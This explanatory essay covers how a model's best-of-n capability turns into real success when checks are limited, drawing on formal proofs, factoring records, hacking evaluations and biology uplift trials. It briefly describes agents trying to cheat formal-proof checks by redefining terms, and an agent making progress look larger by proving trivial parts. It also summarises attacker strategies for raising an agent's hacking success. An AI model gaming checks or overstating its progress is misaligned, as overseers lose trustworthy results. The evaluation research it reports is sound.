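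A model can sometimes identify its own failed attempts, which lets users get closer to its oracle best-of-n score. Suppose two models each have a 20% chance of solving a task, so both have an oracle best-of-10 score of 89%. The first reports success after 95% of its correct attempts and 2% of its incorrect ones, while the second always reports success. In ten attempts, the first model reports at least one success 90% of the time, and 92% of the attempts it reports as successes are correct. A user who picks at random among those therefore gets a correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 20% for the second model. To distinguish the two models, an evaluator needs to record both whether each attempt was correct and whether the model reported success.

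## When the world shows that an attempt has worked

A user who can try an attempt out doesn't need to judge it beforehand. If one of ten keys opens a lock, you can find it by trying each one. In a *real check*, the user finds out whether an attempt works by trying it in the world or running an exact test on it. A user who can run a real check on every attempt gets the model's full coverage, and the verifier gap is zero. Most people can run only a few checks, and then the number of checks limits them more than the number of attempts.

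### What makes a check useful

The best checks give a clear signal, cost little and take little time. They let the user start again from the same position after a failure, and they don't expose or injure anyone. Few activities have a check with all five properties.

| Activity | Signal | Cost of one check | Delay | Fresh start after a failure | Risk to the person checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
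| Formal proof | Exact for the statement as written | Very low | Short | Yes | None |
| Factoring a number | Exact | One multiplication | Almost none | Yes | None |
| Software tests | Clear but incomplete | Low | Seconds to hours | Yes, on a copy | Low |
| Network intrusion | Usually clear | Low | Often short | Only sometimes | Detection and prosecution |
| Laboratory work | Often partial | High | Days to months | Yes, with new materials | Accidents |

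Many activities have a quick check and a slower, more reliable one. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has both in its 134 tasks, each of which an AI agent works on for at least 12 hours. Agents can run their own tests as often as they like, while a separate judge uses hidden cases to score the work they submit. The judge catches failures that the agents' own tests miss.

Laboratory work has the least favourable row in the table. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast this work with mathematics and program search, where checking costs almost nothing and methods that generate and score many candidates have improved bounds on decades-old problems. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A single failed experiment doesn't show that the idea was wrong, because someone may have made a mistake in carrying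 it out.

### Three checks, however many attempts

If a model has written n attempts and the user can check only b of them, chosen at random, the user's chance of success is coverage at b rather than at n. If each attempt has probability p = 0.05 of being correct and the user checks three, that chance is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%, whether the model wrote ten attempts or ten thousand. The oracle score for ten thousand attempts would be practically 100%.

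The extra attempts become useful when the user has a verifier to decide which ones to check. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, as in the second section's example, 32% of the attempts that pass the verifier are correct, which was the precision ceiling for a user who had to commit to one attempt. A user who can check three passing attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.32)^3, or 69%, if the attempts are independent. The model has to write about 21 attempts, on average, for three to pass, and attempts beyond that add little.

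| Real checks | No filter | Filter with f = 0.1 | Filter with f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 3 | 14% | 69% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Checks needed for a 90% chance | 45 | 6 | 2 |

A mediocre filter and a few real checks therefore work far better together than either alone. The filter cuts the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of success from 45 to 6, and the checks make up for most of the filter's mistakes.

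The independence assumption matters a lot. The 32% could be an average over tasks, with the filter passing only correct attempts on about a third of them and only wrong ones on the rest. Three checks would then succeed 32% of the time, the same as one. Real filters presumably fall between these cases. A user can reduce the problem by checking attempts that take different approaches, since attempts that share an approach are likely to fail together.

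An unreliable check also reduces the chance of success. If a correct attempt works only 60% of the time when somebody carries it out, three checks give a 9% chance of success without the filter and a 47% chance with it.

Some users can run fewer reliable checks by accepting the most promising attempts without one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyses an unreliable check that takes few resources, followed by a reliable one that takes more. In the simplest case, the first check gives each answer a score w that equals its true probability of being right. Suppose the penalty is 1 for running the reliable check, 10 for accepting a wrong answer and 5 for rejecting a right one. The expected penalty is then 1 for checking, 10(1 − w) for accepting and 5w for rejecting. The user should therefore reject answers that score below 0.2, accept those above 0.9 and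 run the reliable check on those in between. If most scores are near 0.5, this avoids almost no reliable checks.

Real scores rarely meet that ideal, so Kiyani and colleagues' method adjusts the two cut-offs as results come in. It also sends a few of the clear-cut cases for a thorough check, because the quick check's mistakes on them would otherwise go undetected. On mathematics problems and step-by-step puzzles, the method came close to the accuracy of checking everything thoroughly, with significantly fewer thorough checks.

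Having mathematicians read proofs is a check of this kind, but a scarce one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent answered in ordinary prose, and its built-in verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong. They judged 63 (31.5%) technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) also answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Feng and colleagues say their team couldn't have evaluated answers to all 700 problems. But because the mathematicians graded only answers the verifier had passed, nobody knows how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

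*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 in 700 as a success rate for proving open problems. Eight of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, and the database's "open" label didn't guarantee that a problem was unsolved.

### Formal proofs

Checking a proof takes far less expert time when the model writes it in a language that a computer can check. Lean is the most widely used such language in recent AI work. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against the stated theorem. *Eureka* (2026) describes a service that completes Lean proofs for its users. Generating text took 86% of the running time and checking took 9%. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the system proved at least 99% of the theorems for $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts, which is cheap enough for the user to check everything the model writes.

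Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, applied this to open problems. Their main agent tried 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems, with a limit of 3,000 rounds of work on each, and solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. They then gave the nine solved Erdős problems to a much simpler agent, which wrote proofs, read Lean's error messages and tried again. With 100 independent attempts at each problem, it solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. This test favours the simple agent, because it included only problems that the main agent had already solved.

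Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, and note that this excludes the cost of finding out which problems the search could solve. If the search had cost $300 for each of the 353 problems, each success would have cost almost $12,000.

An exact check removes the verifier gap, but it can't help when no attempt is correct. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) selected 68 of the most interesting and difficult open Erdős problems and gave five AI models one run at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

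Other AI systems have had more success on open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI released results on ten of them on 1 August 2026, all with proofs in Lean. Such proofs settle whether the results are right, but they don't show how many attempts OpenAI made or how many other problems it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that nobody can work out a success rate when only the successes are announced.

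The kernel checks only the statement that somebody wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent proved results about two Erdős problems using one meaning of "density", and the mathematicians then realised that the original questions needed different ones. (The agent solved the corrected versions too.) For the integer sequences, where a model had translated the conjectures into Lean, the agent first had to prove that each definition gave the right opening terms. The same problem arose with prose proofs in Feng and colleagues' project, where 50 of the 63 technically correct answers missed the intended question. So f = 0 holds for the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original question.

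An agent may also try to cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore compared each submission with a trusted copy of the statement and its definitions, and replayed the proof in a separate environment that the agent couldn't alter.

Some open problems are solved by finding an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, instead of a proof. Checking the object can be easy, but someone has to write a checking program for each problem. These programs sometimes accept wrong solutions and sometimes reject correct ones. In July 2026, two problems were withdrawn from a benchmark of this kind because their checkers might have missed correct solutions.

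### Factoring records

Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, without a translation into Lean or a specially written checker. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of such numbers as a challenge in 1991. The largest one factored by 2020 had 250 digits.

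On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260" and almost no explanation of how he had found it. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reported the next day that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but noted conflicting accounts. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credits graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents with helping. Anyone could confirm the result with a single division, regardless of how Lu had found the number.

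Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 270 digits, with the help of Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two factors. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. This check would expose most wrong answers, though it wouldn't prove the answer right. A computer can do the full multiplication instantly.

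*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. The software then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing to find the factors, though checking them took almost no computing. Thousands of independent attempts would be impractical, but people can first test the software on smaller numbers, where a run takes minutes and shows whether the program works.

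Some numbers are still too hard to factor, even though a proposed factorization is easy to check. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers RSA-2048 still infeasible to factor on non-quantum computers.

### Checking along the way

Testing software on small numbers is an *intermediate check*, one the user can make before the whole task is finished. Such checks can save a lot of work on long tasks.

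Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If the user can check every step, they repeat each one until it works, which takes two tries per step on average, or 20 step-tries in all. If they can check only the final result, all ten steps must succeed in the same run. The chance of that is (1/2)^10, so the user needs 1,024 full runs on average, or 10,240 step-tries. Adding one check halfway would remove most of the difference.

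| When the user can check | Average number of step-tries |
|---|---|
| After every step | 20 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 320 |
| After step 10 only | 10,240 |

If a task has k steps that each succeed with probability q, the user has to run an average of k/q steps, counting repeats, when every step is checked, and k/q^k when only the final result is checked. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the task with a check after every step, but exponentially with only a final check.

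Intermediate checks don't need to be perfect. If each step's check passes every correct step and 10% of the wrong ones, a run in which all ten steps pass will be entirely correct 39% of the time. With an exact check at the end, the user needs about 47 attempts at individual steps, on average, to get a correct run. That is more than twice as many as with perfect intermediate checks, but less than a two-hundredth as many as with no intermediate checks.

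Long computer-checked proofs depend on being able to tell when an attempt has worked. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 smaller theorems along the way. If each smaller theorem had a 99.9% chance of being right and none were checked until the end, the chance that all of them were right would have been less than one in a trillion. Instead, agents checked each piece separately, and a correct piece stayed correct while they worked on the others.

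Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, repeated the work in November with less human direction. They gave a team of 1,000 agents 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, and a grader checked each submitted proof. The team finished in 28.7 hours and generated a third as much text as the September project. The comparison is imperfect because this team was much larger and started with 47 results from the earlier proof.

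Both teams also knew that the theorem was true and had a human proof to work from. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof, traces the September version to a 1995 exposition of the original argument. An open problem has no such proof, so somebody has to find the milestones before anyone can check them.

A poor choice of milestones can make progress look greater than it is. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined their agent's failures, they found that it had often proved the easy parts of a problem and left unproved one statement that only slightly reworded the original problem. This is like completing nine trivial steps in the ten-step example when the tenth contains all the difficulty. Instructing the agent not to do this didn't help.

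A check can also reveal why an attempt failed, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than independent ones. If feedback doubled the chance of success after each failure, from 5% to 10% and then 20%, a user would succeed within three attempts 32% of the time, compared with 14% if the chance stayed at 5%. On *EdgeBench*, agents that kept working with their accumulated experience did better than agents that started afresh several times. A coverage figure calculated from independent attempts can therefore be too low for a user who learns from each failure.

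### Computer systems that can and can't be reset

Someone breaking into a computer system can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, because they either obtain access or secret information or they don't. Wei and colleagues argue that this clear signal and the money to be made encourage attackers to spend heavily on retries. Whether attackers can retry depends on the system. Wei and colleagues call an environment *non-stateful* if the attacker can reset it or has many identical copies of it. A *stateful* environment keeps the effects of earlier actions, for instance by locking an account after repeated failures.

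In an environment that can be reset, an attacker can make as many attempts as they can pay for, so coverage is a fair measure of what they can achieve. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt in an environment that can't be reset, which makes single-attempt accuracy the right measure there. The attacker can improve that accuracy only by preparing beforehand.

Their experiments used hacking exercises that require an agent to find a hidden string of text called a flag. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model now well out of date. The main comparison used 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students, and the basic agent solved 58% in one attempt. Wei and colleagues then asked how far an attacker could raise this score with 8 hours of computing on an H100 (a data-centre GPU), which would cost less than $36. The attacker could use the agent's own successes and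 failures but no outside help.

They tested five ways of spending the budget:

- making more attempts
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model revise its instructions after a failure
- training the model on its successful attempts at practice exercises
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

Revising the instructions worked best in the resettable setting. It raised the score by more than 40% over the baseline, which implies a score of at least 81%. It beat making more attempts, although it needed only one extra call to the model after each failure. Allowing longer attempts also helped, but agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same command.

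The gains were smaller when the attacker had only one attempt. The main options left were training and workflow redesign, which both used a lot of computing before the attempt began. Training also had a drawback for attackers who could retry. After longer training, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice exercises, but its attempts became more alike and its coverage over many attempts fell.

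Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number and length of attempts until they can show that the score has stopped rising. They also want separate assessments for systems that can and can't be reset. Both recommendations seem sound. The 40% figure is weak evidence about attacks on real organisations, because it comes from one old model and 36 school-level exercises. An attacker in an exercise also learns at once that a flag is correct, whereas a real intruder may not know whether anyone has noticed them.

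Many real systems fall between unlimited retries and a single attempt. Suppose that after each failed try there is a chance d that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one side wins succeeds with probability

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

This is the formula for the precision ceiling with t = 1 and d in place of f. At p = 0.05, the attacker eventually succeeds 84% of the time if d is 1%, 34% of the time if d is 10%, and 5% of the time if the first failure always ends the attack. The oracle score for a large number of attempts would be close to 100% in all three cases. To estimate the real danger, an evaluator therefore needs to know how likely the defenders are to notice a failure, which no test of the model alone can measure.

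### When every attempt can be carried out

Sometimes the user doesn't need to choose among attempts. The person with ten keys can try them all on the same lock, so coverage is the relevant figure. When each attempt goes to a separate target, single-attempt accuracy is the relevant figure, because the average number of successes is the number of attempts times that accuracy. A charity that sends a different appeal to each of 1,000 people, each with a 2% chance of bringing in a donation, can expect about 20 donations without knowing in advance which appeals will work. Its best-of-1,000 score would be practically 100%, but that is only the chance of receiving at least one donation.

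Carrying out every attempt works only if the attempts don't interfere with each other. A patient who takes ten candidate medicines at once can't expect the right one to work as it would alone, and an engineer can't build ten different bridges across the same stretch of river.

Each try also has to be worth its cost. If a success is worth $100 and each try costs $2, a try is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 2%. If each failure also does $10 of damage, the chance has to be above about 11%. With p = 0.05, the user should keep trying in the first case and not start in the second. With the filter from the three-check example, 32% of the passing attempts are correct, so trying those is worthwhile in both cases.

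## Biological tasks: what trials with people show

A model's oracle score is hard to reach in laboratory biology because checks are slow and people often can't tell what a result means. The most direct evidence comes from *uplift trials*, which compare what people achieve with and without access to AI models. In the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with models completed the main tasks about as rarely as beginners with only the internet. Researchers later reviewed the records of one task and found that many beginners had asked for the right materials and then used the wrong ones.

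### Why laboratory feedback is hard to use

More computing can do little to shorten an experiment on living cells because, as Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) point out in *LabBench*, cells grow and respond at their own pace. The experiment's result may also be unclear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) lists failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of daily lab work.

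Because poor handling can also make an experiment fail, a beginner may need many failures to rule out a model's advice. Suppose the beginner thinks there is a 50% chance that the advice is right. In the beginner's hands, good advice works 40% of the time and bad advice never works. After one failure, the chance that the advice is right is still

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 38%.

After a beginner has failed four times, the probability that the advice is good is 11%, and it falls below 5% only after six failures. For a skilled technician, who succeeds with good advice 95% of the time, it falls below 5% after one failure. If each try takes two weeks, the beginner needs twelve weeks to learn what the technician learns in two. A beginner who repeats the same handling mistake every time learns even less, because the failures are not independent.

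Scientists run into a similar limit. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 people, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. Participants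 received goals but no instructions, had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

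The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low rates to hard tasks, a short period and the participants' inexperience.

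Models did seem to help with parts of the work. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

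Models that beat experts on written biology tests gave novices little help in the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that novices lack "the foundational knowledge to recognize incorrect or incomplete responses". A novice would then be a verifier with a high false acceptance rate. The trial didn't measure this, but the participants' opinions fit it. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The people with models had apparently noticed that the models were often wrong, but it is harder to know which answers are wrong.

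Another explanation is that participants didn't get the models' best answers. Two fifths of the participants who had models never uploaded an image, although the models could comment on photographs of an experiment. But heavier users did not do significantly better on the easiest core task. In an article for METR, which evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers writes that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. The result still surprised most specialists, and several lowered their estimates of the risk.

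Before Active Site's trial began, Ho and Berg (2025) warned in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that laboratory trials may overestimate the uplift a real attacker would get, because they supply a laboratory that the attacker would have to find. They may also underestimate it, because they allow less time than a determined attacker would take. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and only eight weeks.

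People also disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. The usual argument is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to put into words and comes mostly from practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that biosecurity specialists may be relying too much on this barrier. The trial's results partly support both views. Most participants completed the easiest core task, which the organisers had expected to be hard because of the tacit knowledge involved, but hardly any completed all three.

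### Correct materials, wrong choices

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and RAND (a research institute), published a recount of one core task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the group with models. The task was the only one of the 22 steps that fewer people completed with models than without.

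Each participant first had to choose the right items from a list of 17, and a suitable method for combining them. The original analysis counted a choice as correct if the right items were among those requested. By that standard, 56 of the 60 people who requested anything chose correctly. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so almost all the failures appeared to have happened during the lab work.

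But many participants had requested several extra items, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage | Participants |
|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Had the right items among those requested | 56 |
| Used the right items in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

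The original count worked like an oracle best-of-n score. Participants passed if the right choice was anywhere in their set, although they still had to identify it. Someone who requested all 17 items would presumably have passed. In the terms used for models, coverage was 93% (56 of 60), selected accuracy was 55% (33 of 60), and the verifier gap was 38 points.

The recount changes the explanation of the failures. Forty-eight people requested materials but did not complete the task. Under the original count, 44 of them appeared to have failed at the practical work. After the recount, only 17 had clearly failed there, and the other 31 had used the wrong items or an unsuitable method. Of the 29 people who made workable choices, 41% succeeded.

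Some of the 31 would have failed at the bench anyway. If the 41% rate had applied to all 60 people, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. These figures cover only the group with models, so they can't show how much the difference between the two groups would have grown with better advice.

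Not all of the 38-point gap comes from participants failing to select the right answer among those the model gave. In some conversations, the model may have given both right and wrong advice, and the participant followed the wrong advice. Someone better at judging the answers would have succeeded. In others, the model may never have given the right advice, and the participant had the right items only because they had requested so many. Choosing among the model's answers would not have helped that participant, who needed a better prompt or a better model.

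The stage counts don't separate these cases. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues report the same for this task. The second case was therefore probably common, and the gap overstates the gain possible from better selection alone.

Slow feedback wasn't the whole problem either. Participants could send in finished products every day and get test results within 24 hours, but someone with no product to send learned only that something had gone wrong. A person with the right knowledge could also have worked out the correct choice on a computer before starting any lab work, but a beginner would first have had to know that such a check existed.

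The models in the trial are now old. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they are much less affected by poorly written prompts. These changes mostly improve the model's advice rather than the user's judgement, but better advice can make up for poor judgement. If nearly every answer is right, it hardly matters which one the user picks. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore suggest that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

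How much more is uncertain. Even with perfect advice, about two thirds of the 77 participants would have failed this one task if the 41% rate at the bench had stayed the same, although newer models may also help more with the practical work. Progress from one model to the next isn't always large. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest model was highly capable on biology benchmarks, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

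### Novices who scored below the models they used

Models helped novices a great deal on written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The 57 participants worked entirely on computers. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

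Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval as one for an *odds ratio*, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. On three of the four tests with scores for experts, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet.

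On many of the tests, models alone scored even higher than novices using models. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25% and a model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about research tasks, novices with models scored 42% and a model alone scored 61%. Novices would have scored much higher on these tests if they had pasted each question into that model and copied its answer, so their own contribution lowered their scores.

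Zhang and colleagues mostly compare the novices with whichever model scored best on each test, which is a little unfair because participants couldn't know in advance which model that would be. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3%, almost the same as the average model (41.1%). On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they scored 27.8%, beating even the best model (21.1%). However, a few participants had found questions from that exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

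The novices may have underperformed because they asked badly, so the model never gave the right answer, or because they saw the right answer and submitted something else.

Some evidence suggests that participants were poor at choosing among the models' answers. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that those who overruled them were often replacing right answers with wrong ones. However, the same pattern could arise if people defer most on easy questions. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

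The evidence for poor prompting is less direct. The models working alone received each question in full, with an instruction to identify every correct statement. Participants could ask whatever they liked, and about a fifth of them didn't report getting direct answers to key questions.

An evaluator could separate the two causes by marking every answer that appears in the conversations, as well as the one the participant submits. In the molecular biology test, the model alone scored 49% and the novices 25%. If the right answer had appeared in, say, 40% of the conversations, prompting would account for 9 points of the loss and selection for 15.

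Selection was probably a larger problem than prompting in this study, because each participant had the question in writing and could have given it to the model unchanged. Prompting was probably a much larger problem in the Active Site trial, where participants had to work out what to ask, describe what they had done and notice which details mattered.

Zhang and colleagues also observe that misleading answers can hinder misuse more than refusals do. A user recognises a refusal at once and looks for another way, but a plausible wrong answer can lead them to pursue an approach that won't work while making them more confident. This only works on people who can't tell that the answer is wrong, so it would be a weaker defence against experts.

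Models made no significant difference on one task, a written virology problem. Participants scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, so there was much less for a model to find. On the other tests, models may have helped partly by finding information that the novices couldn't find themselves.

### Trials with experts

Experts should be better than novices at both questioning a model and choosing among its answers. *System cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe some trials with experts. In Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with models averaged 0.64 on written plans for a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The trial had 33 participants, and the difference was statistically significant. Graders did not consider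 any of the plans fully viable.

Average scores are hard to convert into a chance of success. If a plan had ten independent parts, and each were right with a probability equal to the average score, all ten would be right about 1% of the time at a score of 0.64 and 0.005% of the time at 0.37. The first chance is more than 200 times the second, although the scores differ by a factor of only 1.7. The parts of real plans aren't independent, but the example shows why a moderate gain in score could matter a great deal and why a plan with a good score will often fail.

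Whether experts gain more than novices is still unclear. In a 2024 OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was conclusive. Expertise may also need to be in the right subject. In a small 2025 study by Kevin Esvelt, biologists answering questions about an unfamiliar topic did slightly worse with a model than without one, though the difference was not significant. False statements by the model had misled some of them.

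All of these trials tested only written work. The organiser who wrote for METR argues that researchers should start piloting studies of experts now. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research itself needs closer oversight.

Trained people can also misjudge their own product. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that killed more than a dozen people in a 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway, had earlier spent years on a biological programme, with money, laboratories and scientifically trained members. In 1993 it released what members seem to have believed was a deadly agent from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and scientists later found that the material was a harmless variety. None of the group's other biological attacks is known to have hurt anyone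 either.

### Whether a model can read the results for the user

A user who can't interpret an experiment could ask the model to interpret it. If the model read every result correctly, the user would get the full benefit of each laboratory check. But if it mistook one in ten failures for successes and one in ten successes for failures, the user would be in the same position as in the second section's example, where only about a third of the accepted attempts were correct.

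OpenAI's BioBasicsBench tests this with 100 routine tasks based on raw data from real experiments. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available marks and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI cautions that a higher score doesn't make a model's judgement reliable in a laboratory. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw that the results fell into two patterns but matched them to the wrong samples, so it selected the wrong sample. In another, it missed some objects and counted empty places as objects, so its total was about 12% too high.

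Models also have trouble with laboratory images in other tests. In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) collected 161 questions about the kinds of images biologists use at work. Specialists found the questions straightforward, but the leading models could not answer them accurately. *BIABench* (2026), which has agents carry out whole image analyses, attributes part of the remaining gap between agents and experts to the agents' unreliability and weak self-checking.

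Models also have to notice when an experiment has gone wrong. DeepTech深科技 describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, a project in which seven models controlled equipment in two automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments. The organisers chose simple chemistry, such as mixing solutions to match a colour, because the tests were quick, cheap and easy to repeat. Even so, GPT 5.5 scored 90.7 for finding good recipes in simulation but only 16.5 with real equipment.

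In some runs, the organisers secretly made the equipment measure out the wrong amounts. The models got back to their target in 12 of the 20 runs where this had a real effect. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and concluded that the system had changed, but it kept combining data from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi also detected that the results no longer matched, but attributed this to noise and never recovered. Gemini, which had the best score for finding recipes, failed in all three of its disturbed runs.

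Choosing experiments well would make slow feedback less of a problem, since the user would need fewer checks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so it can detect only large differences between models.

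In *LabBench*, agents choose the next step at 20 decision points taken from real laboratory records. Graders compare each choice with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Overall, the five agents met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but 21% of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The laboratory's decision wasn't necessarily the only good one. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, sells this kind of data.

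Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had. It got all five right. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it. The evidence is weak because each task was run only once, but it suggests that a good prompt can bring out an answer that a model would otherwise miss. However, the people who wrote the added sentences knew what the laboratory had decided, and a novice would have to write them without knowing which evidence mattered.

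## Whether an oracle score is the right measure of dangerous capability

An evaluator who tests whether a model can break into a computer usually wants to know what an attacker could do with it. Getting from an oracle score to an attacker takes an argument with three premises:

- The model succeeds in at least one of n attempts.
- Somebody who wants to do harm can have the model make n attempts.
- That person can recognise the successful attempt, or doesn't need to.

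If all three premises hold, the score indicates what that person can achieve. Testing the model supports only the premise about the model. The other two depend on the person's money, skill and equipment, and on the safeguards around the model.

### Whether the success is real

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and a grader checks for 16 signs of progress. The model earns full marks if it runs arbitrary code on the target in any attempt. Otherwise, the score counts every sign shown across the five attempts, so it can be higher than an oracle would get by choosing the best single attempt. For example, if the model's best attempt shows six signs and another shows two different ones, it scores 8 out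 of 16 rather than 6.

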